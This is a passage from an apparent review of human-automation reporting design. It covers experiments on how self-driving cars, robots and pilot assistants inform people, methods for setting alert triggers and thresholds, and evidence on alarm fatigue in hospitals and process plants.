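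Other display studies fit this explanation. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes an experiment by Colley and colleagues in which marking objects in this way raised situation awareness without changing cognitive load. In another of their experiments, showing the car's own planned path increased trust, but showing the predicted paths of other road users increased cognitive load. The car has one planned path, while a busy junction may have a dozen predicted paths that keep changing, and some of them will be wrong.

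Constant perception graphics also let a passenger spot something the car has failed to detect, since the passenger may notice that a pedestrian has no mark. Alerts can't do this because the car can't send one about something it hasn't detected, which was the trouble with the wet concrete. The passenger has to be looking, though, and the graphics must come from the same software that steers the car.

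Passengers often won't be looking at a visual explanation. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) note in *TimelyTale* that visual explanations may not get through to passengers who are busy with something else, and that speech may work better for people whose eyes are occupied. However, speech is much harder to ignore than a picture.

### Speaking at every event or only at some

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared two policies for when a self-driving car should speak to its passengers. Forty-one people sat in the front passenger seat of a virtual-reality simulation of the car. On some rides, a recorded voice described every event as soon as it began. On others, the voice was selective, and either spoke at once, spoke 20 seconds later or stayed silent. Everyone experienced both policies, and whenever the car spoke about a given event, it used the same wording and voice.

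Participants watched the road in two of the six situations. In two others, they did a counting task on a phone, with regular pauses for advertisements. In the remaining two, they watched a video on the phone without a break. After each event they rated the car's communication from 1 to 7. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the rating when the voice spoke at every event, then the rating under the selective policy. Higher ratings are better, except for interruption, where lower is better.

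| Situation | Passenger's activity | Selective policy | Interruption | Appropriateness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.66 → 4.46 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90 → 1.63 | 4.37 → 4.61 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with pauses | Immediate | 1.90 → 2.46 | 6.05 → 6.07 | 5.88 → 5.93 |
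| Later arrival time | Phone task with pauses | Delayed | 4.02 → 2.56 | 4.17 → 5.20 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Video | Delayed | 4.34 → 2.51 | 4.05 → 5.00 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown | Video | Silent | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.68 → 5.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 |
| **Average** | | | **3.71 → 2.14** | **4.50 → 5.09** | **4.51 → 3.71** |

The large fall in interruption is less impressive than it looks, because about 70 percent of it comes from the three situations in which the selective policy produced no speech and so could hardly interrupt anybody. It is nearly as predictable that silence was of little use.

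The results for delayed messages are more informative, because passengers still heard those messages. Interruption fell by about 1.5 points or more, appropriateness rose by about one point, and usefulness did not change significantly. Almost all of the loss in usefulness came from the silent cases. Delaying a message therefore gave passengers most of the relief that silence did, with little or no loss of information, at least when the news was still worth having 20 seconds later. A warning about an emergency vehicle approaching from behind would come too late.

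It isn't clear why the delay worked so well. The message about the later arrival time came during a pause in the phone task, which is when a designer would want it. The message about the blocked drop-off point came in the middle of the video, without a pause, yet delaying it reduced interruption slightly more. Perhaps a voice is less bothersome when the car isn't doing something unexpected at the same time. Any system that delays messages should check that they are still true before delivering them, as Hamid and colleagues recommend.

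Withholding a message was clearly right only for the mild slowdown. Passengers found that message somewhat useful but still thought the car should have kept quiet, and the appropriateness rating rose by a point and a half when it did. Silence was not rated significantly more appropriate for the pedestrian or the work zone, even though passengers were watching the road and could see what was happening.

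The reason seems to be that they could see the pedestrian but, without the voice, could not tell whether the car had, at least until it slowed down. One participant said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Others wanted only a brief acknowledgement. A mark around the pedestrian, like the ones Kim and colleagues used, might confirm detection without speech, though neither team tested the two together.

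### Trust and the value of silence

Average trust in the car's communication was almost the same under the two policies, at 4.95 and 4.96, because differences between events roughly cancelled out. Trust tended to be lower when the car did not report the pedestrian or the work zone, and higher when it did not report the slowdown. None of these differences was significant by itself, but the effect of the policy varied significantly with the passenger's activity and the importance of the event.

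Passengers' preferences also varied greatly with their trust in automated vehicles. Those who had reported more trust before the rides favoured the selective policy much more strongly. The correlation was 0.79 for ratings of appropriateness and 0.72 for ratings of trust, both very high for this kind of research. Based on a straight line fitted to the published figures, passengers who scored below about 2.8 on the seven-point trust scale would, on average, have found speech at every event more appropriate. The average participant scored 3.51, so this group was not a tiny minority.

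Prior trust had no significant relationship with how much the selective policy reduced interruption. Distrustful passengers seem to have been spared about as much annoyance as everyone else, but they missed the confirmation more. This is a good argument for letting passengers choose how much the car talks, and for not choosing a policy from averages alone, since an average gain of 0.6 points can include many people who are worse off.

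A distrustful passenger may also become more trusting after twenty uneventful rides. Each session lasted about an hour, and 33 of the 41 participants had no experience of automated vehicles, so the experiment can't show whether the wish for confirmation fades with experience.

### The same message, rated differently

When the emergency vehicle approached, both policies played the same recording at the same moment, but passengers rated it as more interrupting under the selective policy (2.46, compared with 1.90 under the other policy). Hamid and colleagues report this difference without explaining it.

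One possible explanation is that passengers noticed each message more under the selective policy because they heard only three, compared with six when the car spoke at every event. Another is that they judged each message against the others on the same set of rides. When the car spoke at every event, the emergency message was the least annoying of the six, and the rest scored between 3.68 and 4.39. Under the selective policy, the car said nothing at half of the events, and even a welcome message may have seemed like an interruption compared with silence.

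If people really notice a rare message more, that helps in an emergency, and the higher interruption rating is hardly a drawback. If they only used the scale differently, designers should be careful about comparing interruption ratings between systems that report often and systems that report rarely. Measuring how quickly passengers looked up would help show which explanation is right. The difference may also be due to chance. Its p-value was 0.036 after correction for the six situations, but the researchers made the same six comparisons for each of four ratings.

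### What the speech experiment leaves open

For the selective policy, the researchers decided in advance what the car would do in each situation. They also supplied the passenger's state to the software, which did not have to detect it. A real system would sometimes mistake a dozing passenger for an attentive one or an important event for a trivial one. The results therefore show how people respond to sensible choices made by hand, but they don't measure how well a machine can make those choices.

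Each situation also had only one selective treatment, so nobody experienced a delayed message about the pedestrian or silence about the blocked drop-off point. The apparent difference between delaying and withholding could therefore come partly from the events. Researchers would have to test all three treatments on the same event to separate the effect of the treatment from that of the event.

The study also did not measure safety or what passengers understood. Their pupils widened more during the road events when the car was silent, which Hamid and colleagues take as a sign that they were still responding to the scene. But pupils also widen with mental effort, so the passengers may have been working harder to make sense of what was happening. The participants were all between 19 and 30 and had no driving to do, so the results are weak evidence about older passengers or people who may have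 to take control.

### Steady and pulsing light

Huang, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Designing Transparency for Automated Driving*, tested people who had to take control. Fifty-four participants, mostly students, supervised a simulated self-driving car while doing a number-finding task. Ambient light, designed to be noticed at the edge of their vision, showed how uncertain the system was. The light was green in normal conditions, yellow in fog or near roadworks, and red in heavy rain or dense fog.

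The light had a constant brightness for one third of the participants and flashed every three seconds for another third. For the rest it "breathed", growing brighter and dimmer in a cycle that took five seconds when green, three when yellow and one when red. In all three groups the light was always on and changed colour with the conditions. The experiment therefore compared three continuous displays that carried much the same information but demanded different amounts of attention. It did not compare constant with event-triggered reporting.

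In the most difficult events, the car told the driver to take over with three seconds' notice, for example because a stopped vehicle appeared 33 metres ahead in dense fog. The rhythm of the light made no significant difference to any of the four measures of how well drivers coped, including their reaction time. However, drivers reported a higher workload with flashing or breathing light than with steady light, so the movement seems to have taken up attention without detectably improving their driving.

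Huang and colleagues nevertheless recommend breathing light where safety comes first, because it raised skin conductance, a sign of bodily arousal. This is weak support, since arousal may make a driver more alert but may equally be part of the higher workload, and the takeovers themselves did not improve.

Half of the participants also saw a short text whenever the light turned red, such as "Dense fog area, visibility too low". Drivers who saw this event-triggered message on top of the continuous display reacted faster and kept a longer minimum time to collision. Some took over before the alert, probably because the text had already described the hazard.

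The same drivers accepted the system less and considered it less useful. As in Koo and colleagues' experiment, people did not prefer the kind of reporting associated with safer driving. These drivers also moved about more within the lane, which Huang and colleagues interpret as reduced stability. In the dense-fog event, though, drivers had to steer round a stopped vehicle, so some of the extra sideways movement may have come from turning earlier or more sharply.

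All of these results are less certain than the p-values suggest. With 54 people divided into six groups, an analysis that counts each person once should have 48 degrees of freedom for error, roughly the number of independent observations left to estimate random variation. The paper reports between 65 and 96. The researchers seem to have counted several measurements from one person as if they came from different people, which makes chance differences look significant too often. This problem applies equally to the extra workload from moving light and the faster reactions with text.

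The trade-off between safety and liking does appear elsewhere. The *Multi-Session* paper describes an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which drivers who saw the car's uncertainty shown as bars on the dashboard took control sooner but trusted the automation less. In a study by Beller and colleagues, however, a simple face-like symbol for uncertainty increased both trust and situation awareness. The lower trust in Helldin's experiment isn't necessarily a fault, since a driver in dense fog, for example, probably ought to trust the car less.

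### An information panel for Army pilots

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, studied 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. In a desktop simulation, the pilots had to respond to warning lights, tune radios, keep a moving circle on a target and balance fuel between tanks, all at the same time. An automated assistant could take over any of these tasks when it estimated that the pilot's workload was too high, and hand them back when it estimated that the workload was too low.

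In the "transparent" sessions, a panel constantly showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the assistant would act. In the "opaque" sessions, the pilots had only the switches that turned the automation on and off. Each pilot did two ten-minute sessions with the panel and two without. The assistant either suggested a change and left the decision to the pilot, or made the change itself.

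Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload, worsened multitasking and monitoring, and reduced comprehension and projection, the second and third levels of situation awareness. They advise the Army to hide such information by default and provide it selectively or on request. However, the averages in their results mostly show the opposite effects, so the study is not strong evidence against a constant display.

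| Measure | Without panel | With panel | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rated after the session (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | No |
| Workload rated during the session (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.3 | No |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Score for monitoring the warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 | Yes |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | Yes |

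These figures average the sessions in which the assistant made suggestions and those in which it acted by itself. On average, the pilots multitasked better with the panel, monitored the lights slightly better and were more than twice as good at predicting what would happen next. Only their comprehension was worse. They did not feel they were working harder.

A sign error would explain the contradiction. For the workload analysis, Vogl and colleagues reversed the performance scores so that a higher number always meant more workload. The opaque sessions have higher reversed scores, and so poorer performance, but the researchers read those scores as evidence of efficiency. Similarly, the formula that best separated the two kinds of session gave projection a negative weight, but the researchers treated high results from it as evidence of good projection. The conclusions could instead be right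 and the printed averages wrong, but only if several separate figures were wrong in the same direction.

If the averages are correct, the panel improved projection more when the assistant took over jobs without asking than when the pilots made the decision. Projection rose from 0.21 to 0.72 in the first case and from 0.36 to 0.54 in the second. This is plausible, because pilots who can watch the workload estimate approach a threshold have some warning of what the assistant will do, and they need that warning most when they can't refuse.

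Pilots who made the decisions themselves also had much better comprehension, with or without the panel. One comprehension question asked which jobs the assistant had recently been doing, and people more easily remember a switch they pressed themselves. Leaving the decision to pilots may therefore give them some of the information a report would.

The experiment has other limits as a test of constant reporting. The panel let pilots adjust how the assistant made its decisions, so it gave them extra control as well as extra information. And one of the projection questions was how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, which has little to do with flying.

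### Pushed and requested information

Vogl and colleagues recommend providing information on request, but none of the four experiments tested this. The results therefore can't show whether people do better when a system sends them information automatically or when they have to ask for it.

Experiments with remote vehicles provide some indirect evidence. Wang, Xing and colleagues found that people had higher awareness when a vibrating vest signalled approaching vehicles than when they had only camera views, which they had to search for the same information. In Mitchell and colleagues' drone missions, the operators had everything they needed on the screen, but most of the waiting time still came from things they had not noticed. Nobody in either experiment had to request a report, but requests have a similar weakness, because a person must think to ask for a report just as they must think to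 look at a display.

Relying on requests also has a drawback. Kim and colleagues point out in *TimelyTale* that passengers often break off what they are doing to look at the road, so they can be interrupted even when the car is quiet. They add that in some studies, occasional looks were not enough to maintain situation awareness. The hospital doctor who kept wondering about blood tests had the same trouble.

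Still, people who check for updates themselves can choose when to be interrupted, which is an advantage when nothing is urgent. On-request access would suit the silent cases in *When2Talk*. One participant was "comfortable with delay, but not with losing the update completely". If the car kept its unspoken messages in a list on the passenger's phone, a curious or distrustful passenger could look up why it had slowed down without anyone else having to hear the explanation. A remote operator needs more than a list, because a stuck robot needs help even if nobody thinks to check.

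The table below shows what each comparison found. For the Army study, it follows the printed averages instead of the researchers' conclusions.

| Study | Recipient | Channel | Comparison | What improved | What worsened or stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Passengers in real cars | Graphics over the road view | Perception graphics, heat map or both, shown constantly or only at risky moments | Trust, perceived safety and awareness with perception graphics; less anxiety when they stayed on | No added cognitive burden from perception graphics |
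| Hamid and colleagues | Passengers in virtual reality | Speech | Message delayed by 20 seconds instead of immediate | Less interruption, more appropriate | No significant change in usefulness or trust |
| Hamid and colleagues | Passengers in virtual reality | Speech | Silence instead of an immediate message | Less interruption; more appropriate for the mild slowdown only | Less useful |
| Huang and colleagues | Drivers in a simulator | Ambient light | Flashing or breathing light instead of steady light | No measure of takeover performance | Higher workload |
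| Huang and colleagues | Drivers in a simulator | Text | Explanation at high uncertainty instead of none | Faster takeover, longer time to collision | Lower acceptance and perceived usefulness; more movement within the lane |
| Vogl and colleagues | Army pilots in a desktop simulation | Information panel | Constant panel instead of none | Projection, multitasking, monitoring | Lower comprehension; no significant change in rated workload |
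| Wang, Xing and colleagues | People monitoring a simulated car or drone | Vibrating vest | Vest added to camera views or used instead of them | Awareness | No significant change in workload |

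## Setting the trigger and its threshold

People can overlook what is already on their screens, so the system has to send some reports automatically. To set this up, a designer decides what the person needs to hear about, then turns that into a measurement and a threshold that software can check.

### From a decision to a number

The operator of the delivery robots can take only a few actions. A designer can list them, identify which changes would lead the operator to take each one, find a signal that shows each change, and then set a threshold for that signal. Designers who start with the sensors instead tend to end up with messages about whatever is easy to measure.

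| Decision | Change that bears on it | Signal | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer the robot by remote control | It can't continue along its route | Time without moving, away from an address | More than 60 seconds |
| Bring the robot back early | Its battery won't last the trip | Battery charge | Below 20 percent |
| Tell the customer about a delay | The order will arrive later than promised | Estimated arrival time | 5 minutes from the last estimate the customer received |
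| Stop the robot and inspect it | It isn't moving as its software expects | Gap between predicted and measured position | Larger than the usual prediction error |

The table omits "Robot has slowed down" because it leads to no decision. The same exercise could refine the list of four events for self-driving cars.

A signal is only a proxy for the change it is meant to detect. A robot that has stood still for a minute may be blocked by a fence, or it may be waiting at a long red light. Before setting the threshold at 60 seconds, the designer should check records of past trips to see how long harmless stops last.

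The threshold must also leave enough time to act. The international standard for alarms in process plants (IEC, 2022) distinguishes between the alarm's setpoint, the point at which harm begins and the time allowed for a response. Suppose a robot uses half a percentage point of charge a minute, the operator may take 10 minutes to respond, and the robot may then need 20 minutes to get home. It needs 15 points for that half-hour, and a reserve of 5 brings the threshold to 20 percent. A threshold of 10 percent would produce fewer messages, but many would arrive too late for the robot to get home.

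### Fixed limits and changes since the last report

The simplest trigger is a fixed limit. The system reports when

*y* ≥ *L*, or *y* ≤ *L* for values that should not fall too low,

where *y* is the measured value and *L* the limit. The graded alerts in *The Ballad of the Bots* combine several such limits. People find them easy to understand and to check, but a limit that suits one situation may be wrong in another. Sixty seconds without movement means little at a busy crossing and a good deal on an empty pavement.

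A second kind of trigger responds to change. *New Control Paradigms for Resources Saving* describes a rule that engineers call *send-on-delta*, which they use to reduce traffic between sensors and controllers:

|*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t*ₖ)| ≥ Δ

Here *y*(*t*) is the current value, *y*(*t*ₖ) is the value in the last report, and Δ is the smallest change worth reporting. If the customer last heard "12:30" and Δ is 5 minutes, the system sends the next message when the estimate reaches 12:25 or 12:35.

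Because the rule compares the current value with the last report, not the previous reading, it also catches slow drift. A position error that grows by a centimetre a second never jumps, but it reaches two metres after 200 seconds. If no report arrives, the recipient can infer that the value is still within Δ of the last report, provided the sensor and the connection are working.

In *Basic Send-on-Delta Sampling for Signal Tracking-Error Reduction*, Diaz-Cacho, Delgado and colleagues (2017) let software adjust Δ continuously to produce a chosen average number of messages. The receiver could follow the signal much more closely than with periodic messages for the same average traffic. They tested the method on three signals that change quickly and then settle, which suits it. The receiver was also a machine, and a Δ that grows during busy periods might confuse a person, because the same five-minute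 delay might produce a message in the morning but none in the afternoon.

### A robot that reports when its predictions fail

A third kind of trigger compares what happens with what the system itself predicted, so the same event may call for a report in one situation and not in another. A robot slowed to a crawl would report the delay if it had expected an empty street, but not if it had expected a crowd.

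Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, built such a trigger from a measure called the *surprise index*. It is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed:

SI(*e*) = sum of π(*i*) over all *i* with π(*i*) < π(*e*)

where π is the predicted probability distribution and *e* the observation. For a continuous quantity such as position, an integral replaces the sum. The index runs from 0 to 1, and *low* values mean high surprise. With a normal distribution, it equals the probability of landing at least as far from the mean, in either direction, as the observation did. If the prediction has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, an observation of 12.2 lies 2.2 standard deviations away, and the index is about 0.03.

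The algorithm works as follows:

1. Before setting off, the robot simulates its trip ten times with everything it knows about the surroundings. It stores the predicted positions for each moment.
2. From the same simulations it calculates its confidence of finishing in time, and reports this to the supervisor.
3. Every second during the trip, it calculates the surprise index separately for each of three indicators, its *x*, *y* and *z* coordinates, and keeps the lowest.
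4. If the lowest index is below the threshold δ, the robot simulates the rest of the trip from where it is now, including any obstacles it has discovered, and reports its new confidence.
5. Otherwise it carries on without a report.

Taking the minimum of the indices prevents normal readings from hiding an abnormal one. For example, indices of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.03 average 0.58, which looks normal, but their minimum is 0.03.

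The confidence figure weighs how far the simulated trips beat or miss the time limit. Suppose the limit is 60 seconds, eight of the ten simulated trips take 50 seconds and two take 80. The successes contribute 0.8 × (10 + 1) = 8.8, since the formula adds one to each margin, and the failures 0.2 × 20 = 4. The confidence is then 8.8 ÷ (8.8 + 4) = 0.69, which the robot would report as "good confidence". (The formula as printed can't give a value below 0.5. The calculation here takes the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures first, which is probably what Conlon and colleagues intended, because their robot did report "very bad confidence".)

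The trigger detects that the predictions have failed, and the report gives the likely effect on the task. Separating the two is sensible because a surprise may be harmless. However, the algorithm reports after every trigger, even when the confidence has not changed. A designer could avoid needless messages by reporting only when the confidence label changes, say from "good" to "fair".

Conlon and colleagues tested seven thresholds (δ) from 0 to 1 in simulated trips where a robot met a patch of rough ground and then an unexpected wall. The robot assessed itself only once, before setting off, when δ was 0, and behaved much like a system that reassesses at every step when δ was 1. Higher thresholds tended to produce smaller errors in the latest confidence report (*r* = −0.75) but a larger share of task time spent computing (*r* = 0.86). Checking for surprise took about 3 milliseconds, while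 each full reassessment took 46 seconds on average.

These results are about computing load, not human workload. Nobody received the reports during the threshold tests, so the experiment can't show how many a supervisor could handle. The "error" was the difference between the latest report and the confidence the robot would have calculated at that moment, and didn't take into account how the trip turned out. A robot with a poor simulation could therefore be confidently wrong at every threshold and still have a low error.

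In a later demonstration with a real robot, the team set δ to 0.05, between the two lowest values they had tested. When a cardboard box blocked its path, the robot reported "very bad confidence", and the supervisor steered it round the box and handed control back. This worked in ten runs, but the supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew what the reports meant and knew to expect a box.

The 46-second calculation would matter to a real operator, since a robot might block a pavement for that long before anyone heard about it. The robot could send a short message when the trigger fires and add the confidence figure later. Conlon and colleagues also suggest different thresholds for different tasks. A Mars rover might use a high threshold to catch surprises early, and a food delivery robot a low one to avoid needless delays.

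### When a report is worth the interruption

None of these triggers takes into account what the report would cost the person who receives it. The fourth kind does. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out the rule for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and decided whether to offer help with scheduling a meeting. The program estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted help, and acted only if the expected value of acting was higher than that of doing nothing. For reports, the rule becomes:

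*p* × *u*(report, problem) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(report, no problem) > *p* × *u*(silence, problem) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(silence, no problem)

Each *u* is the value, or utility, of one of the four possible outcomes. Setting the two sides equal gives the probability at which a report becomes worthwhile:

*p*\* = *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

A false alarm is a report sent when nothing is wrong, and *F* is how much worse that is than silence. A miss is silence when something is wrong, and *M* is how much worse that is than a report.

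Suppose leaving a robot stuck is as bad as losing 120 seconds of the operator's time, and any report takes 24 seconds, 4 to read and 20 to resume the previous task. Then *F* is 24 and *M* is 120 − 24 = 96, so the system should report once the probability of a problem passes 24 ÷ 120, or 20 percent. If the operator is steering another robot and an interruption would take 72 seconds, *F* rises to 72, *M* falls to 48, and the threshold becomes 60 percent. Horvitz also argues that the threshold should be higher when users are deep in another task.

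LookOut could also ask the user whether to act. Asking is less annoying than an unwanted action but less useful than a wanted one, so it suits intermediate probabilities and gives the program a second threshold. Similarly, a robot operator's screen could show an unobtrusive mark on the map at a probability of 20 percent and sound a tone at 60 percent.

The value of a report also depends on how soon the person would have found out anyway. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, include this in a rule for email alerts:

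net value of alert = (cost per minute of delay × minutes until the person would have looked) − cost of interrupting

This simplified form applies to an alert sent immediately. The full version averages over how urgent the message might be, when the person might look and what they might be doing. Suppose each minute a stuck robot waits counts as a loss of 24 seconds. If the operator would not have looked for five minutes, an alert saves 120 seconds, as above. If the operator would have looked in 45 seconds, it saves only 18 seconds, less than the 24 seconds lost to the interruption.

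Grouping reports can change whether a message is worth sending. Reporting three robots that get stuck at the same time is worth 3 × 18 = 54 seconds, while one message about all three takes 3 × 4 + 20 = 32 seconds. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding values like this overstates the benefit when the messages contain related news.

The rule depends on good estimates of *p*. LookOut's first training set contained about 500 messages that called for a calendar and 500 that did not. If one message in twenty in a real inbox calls for a calendar, a program trained on that mixture will overestimate *p* unless somebody corrects for the difference.

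Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found that poor estimates can make the rule worse than a fixed threshold. Their software decides whether an AI assistant should offer unrequested help, and offers it when

probability that the user accepts ≥ *F* ÷ (*F* + *n* × *M*)

where *n* is the probability that the user needs help. They tested versions of the thresholding step by itself, with probabilities that did not match how often users really needed help. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, the assistant caught 92 percent of the moments when help was welcome, and 72 percent of its offers were right. With the adaptive threshold, the figures fell to 72 and 68 percent. The full system, with training to improve its estimates, reached 99 and 77 percent.

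Capping the number of questions an AI system can ask may also save more attention than calculating whether each question is worth asking. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of restricting the questions that AI agents put to simulated customers. One method allowed a question only if the value of its expected information outweighed the burden of asking. Averaged over eight AI models, this method did not reduce the demand on users' attention, which scored 30.7 on a 100-point scale, compared with 29.5 without restrictions. A cap of between one and three questions lowered the score to 13.7. The agents kept about 90 percent of their task reward under the cap and 96 percent under the calculation.

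That trade-off suits a shopping assistant, but a cap on warnings would be dangerous, because the fourth robot to roll into the road would go unreported. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats such cases separately. It weighs benefits against interruptions, questions, mistakes and lost privacy only where silence is acceptable. For a delivery service, a robot standing in traffic would be on the list of events that the system must report regardless of that calculation.

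### False triggers when nothing is wrong

A threshold of 0.05 sounds strict, since a correct prediction produces an index that low only 5 percent of the time. But a robot that checks often gives chance many opportunities. With three independent indicators, the probability that at least one falls below 0.05 is

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3 percent

for each check. At one check a second, that makes about 513 false triggers an hour, or one every seven seconds, on a trip where nothing is wrong. At 46 seconds each, the reassessments would need more than six hours of computing for every hour of driving.

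Conlon and colleagues' robot clearly did much better than this. When it had accurate knowledge of its surroundings, the lowest of the three indices averaged 0.88 in simulation and 0.91 on the real robot. If the predictions had described the robot's uncertainty correctly, that average could not have been above 0.5, and it would have been 0.25 if the three indices were independent. The predictions must therefore have allowed for much larger errors than the robot made, which may explain its better results. In the simulated threshold tests, the researchers had set a minimum spread of about a metre.

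Wide predictions prevent false triggers but delay real ones. With a standard deviation of one metre and a threshold of 0.05, the robot has to be nearly two metres from its expected position before the trigger fires. That would be soon enough to detect a blocked path, but a delivery robot two metres off course may already be in the road.

A designer with accurate predictions could lower the threshold instead. At 0.0001, the three indicators would produce about one false trigger an hour, but a deviation would have to reach 3.9 standard deviations to trigger a report, compared with about 2 before.

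False triggers do most harm when real events are rare. Suppose 1 percent of checks hold a real event, and a detector reports 95 percent of real events but also 5 percent of the checks where nothing has happened. Out of 10,000 checks:

| | Real event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alert | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alerts, or 16 percent, are right. Catching every real event would raise that share to 17 percent, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would raise it to 49 percent, so working on false alarms usually helps more.

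The same detector's alerts also become less reliable as the robots improve. If real events in this example became eight times rarer, as interventions at Baemin did, and the detector stayed the same, only about 2 percent of its alerts would be right, and the operator would have much better reason to ignore them.

### The cry-wolf effect

People who hear many false alarms respond more slowly and less often to all alarms, including true ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. This response is partly reasonable. In the example with a 20 percent threshold, an alert that is right 16 percent of the time isn't worth an interruption, so an operator who ignores it is following Horvitz's rule better than the software is. But the operator may also ignore the one alert in six that matters.

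When people discover that a system misses problems, they stop trusting that no alert means no problem. They go back to checking for themselves, which adds the work of constant monitoring to that of handling alerts. Misses are also harder to discover than false alarms. An operator usually recognises a false alarm within seconds but may learn of a miss only through a complaint or an accident. A designer who adjusts thresholds in response to operators' complaints may therefore set them too strictly.

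Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the designer needs a better signal, such as one that combines the robot's position with a camera image showing whether the path is clear.

Intensive care units show how far the problem can go. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 adult patients. Nurse researchers then compared 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms with the signals that had set them off. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* puts the total for the unit's 77 beds at more than 2.5 million alarms in one month, which is over 1,000 per bed per day. (This counts every alarm the monitors recorded, which need not equal the number that staff heard.)

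Accuracy varied widely among the six types of heart-rhythm alarm that the nurses checked. Alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, were right 68.7 percent of the time, compared with only 3.3 percent for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm.

More recent papers give similar totals. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites an average of 950 to 987 alarms a day, or about 40 an hour. It also cites a finding that 70.8 percent of these were valid and 15.3 percent false. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* quotes an estimate that 85 to 99 percent of alarms are clinically insignificant. These figures could both be right, because a valid alarm can still be useless. For example, a patient's oxygen level may drop below the limit and recover a few seconds later, before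 anyone needs to act. The monitor has measured correctly, and the fault is in the threshold or the lack of a delay before the alarm sounds.

According to *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care*, several studies have found that more than 60 percent of alarms get no timely response. Many of those alarms needed no response, so this figure does not measure the resulting harm. But between January 2009 and June 2012, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related injuries, 80 of them fatal. The true number may be up to ten times higher. The United States' national patient safety goals included the problem every year from 2014 to 2025.

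### One fault, many alarms

Even a system whose alarms are all true can overwhelm people, because one fault may set off many triggers. Suppose the mobile network fails in the district where the twenty delivery robots work. The missing heartbeats produce twenty alerts within half a minute. Each waiting robot then triggers a second alert when it has stood still for more than 60 seconds, and a third when its customer's arrival time slips by five minutes. The operator receives sixty messages about one fault, none of which mentions the network.

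An explosion hit the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, HSE. The operators' screens gave no proper overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. HSE also lists the excessive number of alarms as a cause, because it made the operators' response less effective. By a widely quoted count, the two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

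Fewer alarms would not have been enough at Milford Haven. The hundreds of alarms the operators received were all for consequences of the fault. No trigger that relied on the valve's indicated position could have fired, because the indication was wrong. To find the fault, the operators needed to compare what went into a vessel with what came out, and a screen showing the whole process would have made that easier.

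An alarm flood is therefore hardest on people just when event-triggered reporting is supposed to help them. The average alarm rate over a month can still look acceptable, since most of the month is uneventful. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, notes that operators don't really need alarms when a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset.

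### Remedies from the control room

Process plants have had detailed guidance on alarms for decades. The main documents are Publication 191 from a British-based users' association, whose fourth edition EEMUA (2024) published in November 2024, the American standard ISA-18.2, and the international standard IEC 62682, which Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) describes as the American one's sister document. The IChemE Safety Centre brings their targets together:

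| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Below 1% | Above 2.5% |
| Alarms that stay active for a day or so | Fewer than 5 (IEC and ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | Many high-priority alarms |

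An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes. At Milford Haven, alarms arrived at about 25 times that rate. If a patient's monitor produces 40 alarms an hour, the nurse gets nearly seven every ten minutes from that bed alone, and *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* notes that intensive care nurses often look after several patients at once.

The forty reports an hour in the delivery robot example would also count as poor, but the limits don't transfer directly. The IChemE Safety Centre explains that the target of one alarm every ten minutes reflects the time an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant recover, and it advises other industries to adjust the figures. An operator who can free a robot in three minutes can handle more frequent reports.

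These numbers also rest more on judgment than on experiments. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the suggested performance levels come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees. Reising and Montgomery (2005) surveyed 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants, and about a third met EEMUA's target of less than one alarm in ten minutes during normal operation. Plants can therefore reach the target, but a low alarm rate doesn't prove that operators handle faults better.

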